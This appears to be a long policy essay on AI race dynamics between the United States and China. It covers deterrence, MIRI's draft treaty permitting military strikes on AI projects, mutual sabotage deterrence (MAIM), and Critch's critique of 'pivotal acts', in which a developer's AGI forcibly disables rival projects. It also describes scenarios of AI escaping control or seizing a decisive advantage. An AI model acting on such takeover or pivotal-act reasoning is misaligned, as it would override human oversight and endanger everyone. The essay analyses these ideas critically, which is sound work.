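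*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that any slowdown is self-sabotage. It says inspections and release tests would cripple American open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify), a field where China already leads. People had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. But safety rules need not hold the United States back as much as a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would set the United States back by perhaps 1–2%, while it has a tenfold advantage in computing power. If those figures are right, protecting the lead is a strong reason to oppose a long one-sided pause but only a weak reason to oppose testing.

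### Whether AGI should arrive sooner

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps gives a separate reason to worry about going slowly. She argues that until AGI arrives, governments cannot tell what their rivals have or how they will use it. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal misjudgement.

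She also thinks AGI itself could make relations more stable. Governments could use it to model how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and to predict how the other side might interpret a move before they make it. Each government could build its own system, and if they tested these systems against common assumptions, their forecasts might converge enough to serve as a basis for diplomacy.

Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that rivals could roughly judge each other's progress from published tests and the size of computing projects. Her timeline now looks too long. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports, governments may not face the decades of ambiguity that she wanted to shorten. Her assumption that rivals can judge each other's progress is doubtful in a race. The volume's editors note that much depends on whether competition itself makes openness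 less likely, and Kreps accepts that a state which discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

Clarity about who was ahead did not calm Soviet leaders in Kreps's Cold War example. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly to offset a large American lead in long-range weapons, which American officials had publicly confirmed the year before. Kreps offers a remedy for misjudgement, but a government that correctly sees itself losing has a commitment problem, and better forecasts could make it more aware of that problem. Her argument supports quick progress that all sides can watch, so it offers little support to an American government that wants to race ahead in secret.

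### What a lead is worth

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI becomes military domination. Different countries may lead in test scores, cyber defence, robotics and factory use. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. He asks whether an advantage works outside the laboratory, can defeat countermeasures and will outlast the next model release.

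Estimates of the American lead over China in AI differ. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a research institute that put the best American model just 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart and found China leading in patents and industrial robots. According to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered, but China is mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

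Anthropic sees four fronts in the competition with China: building the most capable models, using them at home, spreading them abroad, and staying politically stable as AI changes the economy. It thinks models matter most because they drive the other three, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon once China has it. Amodei partly addresses this in the passage Bauschard quotes, which covers both a Chinese project that loses control of its AI and one that keeps control. Bauschard's question about American AI is harder to answer, because a lead protects the United States only if it still controls the systems that give it the lead.

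The dispute over what counts as a lead matters for war because deterrence and provocation may depend on different kinds of lead. To deter an invasion of Taiwan, the United States needs forces that could defeat one, and a model that is a few months ahead may not have strengthened those forces yet. Whether China would attack preventively depends on what its leaders expect American AI to become. A lead in models could therefore alarm China well before it gave the United States much extra protection.

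### When a lead deters and when it provokes

Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, said that Beijing might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Temporal claustrophobia can affect a state that is behind and slipping as well as one that is briefly level. Prasad and Welch themselves mention that in 1941 Japanese leaders saw a chance to attack the United States because they expected to become more dependent on it. The United States already had a much stronger economy, but its lead did not deter them.

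A lead provokes an attack when it is about to change the military balance, but deters one after the balance has changed. In the earlier example, State A attacked when it had an even chance of winning now and a 5% chance later. Suppose instead that its chance has already fallen to 20%. War is then worth 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50 to A, while B can offer it up to 100 for keeping the peace, so A holds back. A attacks only if its present chance of winning is above about 37%.

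The American lead in AI looks more like the second kind. China can still destroy American cities however its AI models rank, so it has far more to lose from a future superintelligence than it has lost so far. Cyberweapons may be an exception, if Anthropic is right that new abilities reach operational use within weeks.

How American leaders describe their aims could also matter. Anthropic says the contest has no finish line, which ought to reassure Beijing that it can survive being second. But in the same paper, Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead and expects an advantage in computing power to compound, and Chinese planners would probably pay more attention to those statements.

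Beijing's response to a September essay by Amodei, a chief executive, seems to support this view, since it was angry but fell far short of preparations for war. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei wanted cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks this may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which fits the claim that a country in the lead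 can still get talks.

### How to tell which kind of lead it is

Years of peace under an American lead would not prove that the lead had prevented war. China might have avoided war because the lead deterred it, or because its leaders did not think AI was decisive.

Changes in the lead would be more informative. The institute cited by the Washington Examiner judged that DeepSeek had matched the best American models in February 2025. After Mythos Preview appeared in 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to "a fully automatic Gatling gun". If a lead deters China, Chinese pressure on Taiwan should have been bolder when DeepSeek had caught up than after Mythos Preview appeared. If a lead provokes China, its preparations against American AI projects should have grown after Mythos Preview. Trade disputes and elections in Taiwan would also affect China's behavior,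 so only a large difference would be strong evidence.

The kind of action a state takes is also evidence of its intentions. A state that steals models still hopes to keep up, while one that plants software to disable the power or cooling of data centres may be preparing to stop a rival it no longer expects to catch. If China built more missile submarines, that would suggest it feared for its deterrent but was protecting it rather than planning to strike first.

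The best evidence would come from an American limit on AI that China could verify and that didn't require China to be weaker. China should ease off in return if it is mainly afraid, but speed up and try to overtake the United States if Dodge and Hochberg are right. Amodei's essay was a poor test because it came with a call to stop selling China powerful chips. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a better test, but a short delay by one company may be too small for Beijing to respond to.

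## The case that halting AI by force would cause the war

In the cases so far, a state attacks because it fears losing a race or has briefly pulled ahead. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would have a different reason to attack. It would want every project stopped, in friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

### Why fear of extinction can justify more force

A state that lost a race for superintelligence might lose its independence, but most of its people would probably live. A nuclear war could easily be worse for them than defeat, so the threat of retaliation gives such a state a strong reason not to attack. That threat is much less likely to deter a government that thinks its people will die anyway if the AI project continues.

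Fear of extinction also increases the number of countries a government might attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that if data centres for advanced AI were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the system that kills everyone. A government that feared loss of control might therefore attack a country too weak to overtake it in AI, or one whose intentions it fully trusted.

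The builder could not satisfy such a government with a better deal either. In Fearon's model, where the whole prize is worth 1, a state with even odds of winning and war costs of 0.1 can expect 0.4 from fighting, so it prefers an even split, worth 0.5. Suppose this state also believes that its rival's project has a 20% chance of destroying everything and that a war would stop the project. An even split is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, no more than war. If it puts the chance above 60%, even the whole prize is worth less to it than fighting, so the only offer it would accept is to stop building.

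The demand to halt AI is modest in one way, because a state that stops keeps its territory and its government, and also its rank if everybody stops. But a government that doesn't share the fear of AI will see powerful countries threatening to attack it unless it gives up a very promising technology.

### From a magazine article to a theory of lawful force

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Just afterwards, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article in *Time*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down their large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on training as methods became more efficient. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing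 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange".

Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear war, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons. He was referring to the risk that the other side might use them after a conventional strike. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, shows how some readers took his position.

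Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He condemned such attacks and argued that they could not work anyway, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. He said only a worldwide ban would help, and states would have to enforce it as they enforce tax law, with force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He thinks vague threats start wars. On one interpretation, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took the polite language of British warnings as a sign of weakness, and Saddam Hussein may have similarly misread American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

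But a clear warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a threat to risk nuclear war over a data centre would sound like a bluff. The United States and China could make the threat more credible by first shutting down their own largest AI projects, since few governments would give up so much unless they feared AI. A government that made the same threat while continuing its own projects would seem to be seeking an advantage over its rival.

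### How MIRI's agreement would work

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would later join. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would monitor compliance.

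The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations without approval. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the coalition would have to approve and monitor the training, and anything larger would be illegal. That cap is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, although people could go on using existing models.

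Governments would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared data centres open to inspectors. The draft also bans research into more efficient training. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, without the ban, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would fit under the cap in a little over two years.

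A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a surprise inspection, and if the council agrees, the suspected country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

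Protective actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The member does not need the council's permission, though the council reviews the action. The target can be another member, a country that has left or one that never joined.

The draft treaty includes rules meant to keep such attacks small. Except in emergencies, members must try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. These rules would help a target distinguish an attack meant to stop a project from the start of a larger war. But a country outside the treaty has made no such promise, and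 it may not believe the attacker's statement.

The draft is weakest in disputes between the United States and China, where the danger of a great-power war is greatest. Because the council works by consensus, either country can block a surprise inspection on its own soil. If American spies found what looked like a secret data centre in China, China could block both an inspection and a finding of violation. The United States would then have to accept the uncertainty or act alone.

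*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this veto by letting a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. A great power might refuse to join on those terms, or ignore a vote it lost. This version also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model slightly above the limits for business reasons could therefore give other countries legal grounds to attack.

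As precedents for protective actions, Scher and colleagues cite sabotage and air strikes against Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

### If a nuclear-armed state refused

Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he thinks has about 50 nuclear bombs. In his scenario, it uses stolen chips to build a data centre that nobody can inspect. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the United States and China would first tell North Korea that they were frightened and that it had to shut the site down. They would tighten sanctions and pursue the smugglers, and their hackers might try to disable the machines. If all this failed, they would destroy the site with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it, but he thinks the possibility should not stop the strike.

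This is a fairly easy case, because North Korea is weak and the two strongest powers are on the same side. Even so, The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mocks the idea that China would not object to an American attack on North Korea. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. A strike that China carried out or joined would be much less likely to set the great powers against each other.

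Russia would be a harder case. Yudkowsky has argued that if the United States, Britain and China believed a large Russian computing cluster might kill everyone, they would not let Russia build it, even if they knew Russia would answer a strike with nuclear weapons.

Whether a strike makes sense depends on the probabilities. Suppose the coalition sees a 10% chance that the Russian project will kill all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 800 million lives. Suppose also that a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 200 million. If the strike is certain to end the danger, the expected number of lives saved is four times the expected number lost. But Russia might rebuild underground. If the strike has only a one-in-five chance of preventing the catastrophe, it saves an expected 160 million lives, fewer than the 200 million it is expected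 to take. If the chance of extinction is 1%, even a strike that is certain to work takes more lives than it saves in expectation.

Nobody knows which of these figures is most accurate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest presumably thought it less likely, so a government could find respected experts to support either view.

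Russian leaders would probably think the risk from advanced AI was small, or they would not be building it. They would see a foreign attack on Russian soil meant to deny Russia a technology. They might hit back at a target of similar value, such as an American data centre, and expect the coalition to stop there. The coalition, believing its fear of AI was obviously sincere, might expect Russia to back down. If both were wrong, a limited strike could escalate into a nuclear war that neither side intended.

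The worst case is a violation by the United States or China. MIRI accepts that a state might break the treaty and "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could finish before others could stop it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project. If they weren't sure of succeeding, they might abandon the treaty and start building too. The other great power would then have to choose between war and a new race against a government that had decided to gamble on winning.

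### When one project stops all the others

A developer or state might also try to impose a halt alone by building a safe and powerful AI first and using it to disable every other project. AI safety researchers call a single act that changes the world's course in this way a "pivotal act".

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to carry out a "pivotal act", which means using its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) lists possible methods, such as hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, or demonstrating such powers and threatening to use them. Critch agrees with supporters of a pivotal act that careless AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe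 one. But he doesn't think the first developer has to shut down the others by itself. Well before it reached AGI, it could show its alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation.

Critch thinks such a plan does harm long before anybody carries it out. Staff change jobs, so competitors would hear of it. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, they would race harder and take more risks to avoid being at the planners' mercy. The planners would also feel pressure to act quickly, before anyone could shut them down or prepare a defence.

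His argument is about companies, but it applies more strongly to states. An AI that could disable every rival's data centres could probably disable other computers too, including some that armed forces depend on. Its owner would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its intentions. Rivals would therefore have the same reason for a preventive attack that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. Even a sincere promise to use the AI only for safety would not remove that reason, because of the same commitment problem.

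Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying AI hardware quickly for emergencies, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a country developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning to build and use these tools. One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" when most institutions don't share the concern, and that supporters of pivotal acts differ from Critch mainly in being more pessimistic about persuading those institutions. Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues for changing course through many acts by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination but thinks it would need less extreme risk-taking.

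### Halts by agreement, by force and by one side alone

People arguing about "a pause" often conflate three policies that carry very different risks of war. In a negotiated halt, the main powers agree to stop and to check on one another. An enforced halt also binds countries that have not agreed to it or no longer agree. In a one-sided pause, a state stops its own projects without trying to stop those of other states.

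A negotiated halt between the United States and China would remove the main danger described in *The Manhattan Trap*, because neither country would have a superintelligence project for the other to attack. MIRI's *Summary* adds that governments which understand the danger of AI may decide to attack AI projects with or without a treaty. The treaty gives them other things to try first, including inspections, a way of settling disputes and an orderly procedure for leaving. If that is right, the risk of war under the treaty should be compared with the risk among equally frightened governments that have no treaty.

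The commitment problem would remain, however, because both countries would keep their chips. A country that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a government planning to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first.

The drafters mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. A government with such a switch would not need to bomb the clusters. But it might be tempted to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and neither side could be sure that the other wouldn't.

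Defenders of an enforced halt say the coalition would seldom have to fight. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes machines that TSMC needs. If China and the United States both joined, a country outside the coalition would have an ageing stock of chips and nowhere to buy more. This argument is persuasive about countries that have few chips now, but it weakens each year the halt is delayed, as chips spread and training needs fewer of them.

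The promise that force would be a last resort is weaker, because the draft lets members skip the earlier steps when time is short. AI improves within months, so a frightened government could see almost any serious violation as an emergency.

A one-sided pause threatens nobody, so it gives rivals no new reason to attack. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. What the United States did next would depend on why it had paused. If its leaders had stopped because they feared extinction, they would see China continuing the same work and also taking the lead, which would give them a second motive to attack. Amodei's voluntary pacing carries less of this danger because it would stop short of giving up the lead.

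### Who thinks enforcement is the greatest danger?

The Spectator's reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". MIRI's own governance team concedes that if only cautious countries stop, war may become more likely and their coalition may need more destabilising countermeasures.

These claims are about what would happen if governments adopted a full or partial halt. No prominent writer appears to make the much stronger claim that attempts to stop AI are now the largest source of war risk, ahead of racing and ordinary military rivalry. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise threats of sabotage, do not rank them above racing, and Scher and colleagues think racing is worse.

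Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so protective actions add little to the risk of war for now, however dangerous they would be. That could change if leaders became convinced that AI might kill everyone before they had agreed on what to do about it. Several governments would then have a reason to attack one another's projects, with no inspectors to correct false alarms and no agreed limit on what an attacker could do. Campaigners who try to frighten governments into a treaty could therefore raise the risk of war if the treaty does not follow quickly.

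## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

MIRI's treaty would let countries attack AI projects under rules a coalition had agreed on beforehand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already proposed a looser arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that rival powers would deter one another because each could sabotage the others' AI projects and had good reason to. They named this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

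### One threat with two motives

Suppose China sees that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of the system, they may be able to dominate China. If they lose control of it, it may destroy China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders do not have to decide which is likelier, because either possibility is a reason to try to stop the project by threatening sabotage.

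Two governments could make identical threats but want different deals, if one fears domination by a rival and the other fears loss of control over AI. Stealing the American model would ease China's fear of domination. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, described such theft as arguably a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would not reduce the risk of losing control, since two projects could then go wrong instead of one.

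The threatened actions escalate in steps. Espionage comes first, because a government has to know how far its rival has got. Covert sabotage of training comes next, followed by open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

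Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to keep the climb from ending in war. Governments would explain the ladder in advance and discuss which projects they could not tolerate. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections that helped rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also avoid fortifying their projects too heavily, because the arrangement works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. (The paper pairs MAIM with measures to keep AI from terrorists and to strengthen American industry.)

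In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides MAIM into a prediction and a recommendation. "Descriptive MAIM" is the prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. "Normative MAIM" is the recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together under that threat, as the safest likely path. A reader could accept the prediction without thinking the outcome desirable.

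### Stopping a project is not like punishing an attack

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, which changes nearly every step.

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance or loss of control |
| What the other side can see | Usually the missiles, in time to respond | The buildings, but perhaps not what the AI can do |
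| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Delays or destroys the project |
| How likely it is to work | Almost certain, if enough weapons survive | Unknown, because the project may recover |
| What happens if everyone waits | Nobody is attacked | Somebody may finish |

The last row shows why sabotage under MAIM has to happen early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally compares the two situations. Let *V* be the value of winning a nuclear war by surprise, *π* the chance that a first strike disarms the other side, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the loss from making the attempt itself. Striking is better than waiting only if *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* is above zero, so *V* must exceed (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

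If a state loses 1 unit by trying to disarm its enemy and another 100 if it fails and the enemy retaliates, then with an even chance of success it should strike only if winning is worth more than 102 units. With a one-in-ten chance, winning has to be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep the peace by making success unlikely, which makes that threshold very high.

In the model, a race for AGI has no such protection. A leader who succeeds is assumed to dominate everyone else, so nobody can punish the leader afterwards. If the leader instead loses control of the AGI, the follower is ruined too. The follower can therefore punish the leader only before the project is finished.

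Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, because a developer may hesitate to start a project that somebody will probably sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme and want it to last only some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify.

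That reply answers some objections, such as Wildeford and Delaney's concern that nobody might know who was behind an AI-driven attack. Knowing the attacker matters much less if the purpose is to stop a project. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because if the United States cannot tell who sabotaged its data centre, it does not know whose limits it has crossed and may blame the wrong country.

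### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could do this reliably. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its makers needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

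Progress may also come in bursts, across many laboratories and sites. The United States alone has at least a dozen advanced developers. A government might miss a breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake that for a bid for superintelligence. A country that wanted to avoid sabotage would have a strong reason to understate its progress, and a rival that discovered the deception would trust it even less.

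Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid, and analysts correctly classify 90% of both real bids and harmless projects. Out of 200 suspicious projects, they would raise the alarm about nine of the ten real bids and 19 of the 190 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A government could tolerate this error rate if an alarm led to a question or an inspection, but not if it led to a missile strike.

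Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This fear is stronger with nuclear weapons, because a first strike may destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, whereas bombing a rival's data centre does not usually stop the rival from bombing yours. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a response to MAIM, argued that a state which reached superintelligence before it was hit could block the attack altogether, a point Mazarr later restated. That possibility creates a different pressure to hurry, since a developer close to superintelligence would want to rush through the period in which it was vulnerable, and its rivals would want to act before that period ended.

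Inspections would help with all of this, but they are hard to obtain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a government that needs inspections to know where a rival stands cannot credibly threaten to attack whenever the rival crosses a certain line. The government would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, and that is closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

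### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes that the line for sabotage be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers. This could bring either dominance or loss of control, the two outcomes that the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent.

Abecassis thinks a state that waited for a recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research, before sabotaging a rival would be too late. If the recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond. Its start might also be unclear. AI systems help human researchers a little more with each release, so a state could approach full automation by steps too small to justify an attack. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies had moved some way toward full automation by September 2026, but it would be hard to say when China should have objected.

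Drawing the line at an AI's abilities is no easier. Developers cannot predict exactly how good a new model will be at finding flaws in software, and they can extend its abilities after training. A model that programs better than any before it will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody wanted that. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which other countries can monitor more easily. This would give up some of the benefits of AI, and it is close to the halt that MIRI later proposed.

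Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems to want to test that threshold. Laws work with vague words such as "reasonable", and Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which avoids vague standards, especially fragile. Yudkowsky, by contrast, took tax law as his model for enforcing a ban.

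Vague red lines work better for deterring attacks than for deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage. A country can avoid the risk of crossing America's red line on cyberattacks by leaving the power grid alone, and it gives up very little by doing so. To avoid every possible red line on AI, a country would have to give up very valuable research, so it has a strong reason to keep testing how far it can go.

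Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same American policy as an argument against MAIM. They note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. If that threat protects power stations, it may also protect data centres. China would then have to risk nuclear war to sabotage an American project, which might deter it from trying.

### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

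Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. Attacks aimed only at an AI project are a form of denial. They are usually less provocative than punishment, but they have to be very likely to work.

The formula for a nuclear first strike can also describe the decision to race. Here *π* is the chance that a state finishes its project despite sabotage, and a state that fails loses only the cost of the project, set at 1. With an even chance of finishing, a state gains on average by racing if it values superintelligence at more than 2. If sabotage works nine times in ten, that threshold rises to 10. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world would value it far above that. If states that are caught also face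 a punishment of 100, the thresholds rise to 102 and 910, as in the nuclear case.

Rehman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without calculations, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try to finish. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

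In the war games that Abecassis had taken part in or studied by April 2025, the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Even physical attacks had not halted AI development in any scenario he had seen. He admits that the sample is small, and players' assumptions strongly affect the results of such games. Still, in practice MAIM may look more like years of mutual sabotage at a tolerable level than a frozen standoff. The two countries would not be at peace in the ordinary sense, since any attack could do more damage than its planners intended.

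If sabotage only delays AI projects, a frightened government will be tempted to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside AI. Better security would increase that temptation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-assisted surveillance could make covert sabotage nearly impossible, leaving only the threat of physical attack. MAIM's supporters therefore want data centres to remain vulnerable, but a company that exposes its models to Chinese intelligence may also expose them to criminals.

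Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that insists on racing. Such a state would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which would slow it down. By refusing talks and inspections while its rivals escalated, it would also reveal its intentions. They doubt that many states would persist under those conditions. It is reasonable to argue that MAIM would delay such a state. But if the state intended to dominate, revealing that would not calm its rivals, and by then the steps they had left would be violent.

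### Does the danger come from MAIM or from superintelligence?

The main defence of MAIM is that its critics blame it for dangers it did not create. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make governments nervous in any race for superintelligence. Without agreed steps short of war, they argue, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to a preventive war once it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves.

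If governments are already frightened enough to attack, they are better off having hotlines, inspections and milder options than having only missiles. The objection that their intelligence might be wrong is then an argument for the inspections in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

This defence of MAIM is much weaker if governments are not yet frightened. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms, which fits China's published AI plans. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that gives one side complete power. Telling such governments that a rival's data centre might be a mortal threat could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

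MAIM's recommendations also create some of the danger. Leaving AI projects exposed makes them easier to attack, and preparing sabotage in peacetime requires putting tools inside the other country's networks. If the other country finds them, it may not be able to tell whether they are there for a future emergency or for an attack next week. Mazarr would instead make AI systems harder to destroy and have both countries promise not to attack them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

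### Three claims that all have to be true

Delaney splits the prediction into three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it, and gives a personal estimate for each.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China will then sabotage American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months | about 60% |
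| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25% for MAIM as a prediction.

The claim about Chinese fear has the same timing problem as the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Delaney thinks that an acceleration over months to years would give China both a reason and the time to act. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply here too.

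Delaney finds the strategic logic of sabotage strong but thinks Chinese leaders would struggle to act on it. Cyberattacks are already normal between the two countries, whereas a missile strike on a civilian data centre would be unprecedented between them. Delaney also notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that could hit the American mainland and that Washington would know was non-nuclear, so American commanders might assume an incoming conventional missile was nuclear. China may therefore have no option for a limited physical strike on the United States, although planners on both sides talk as if it did.

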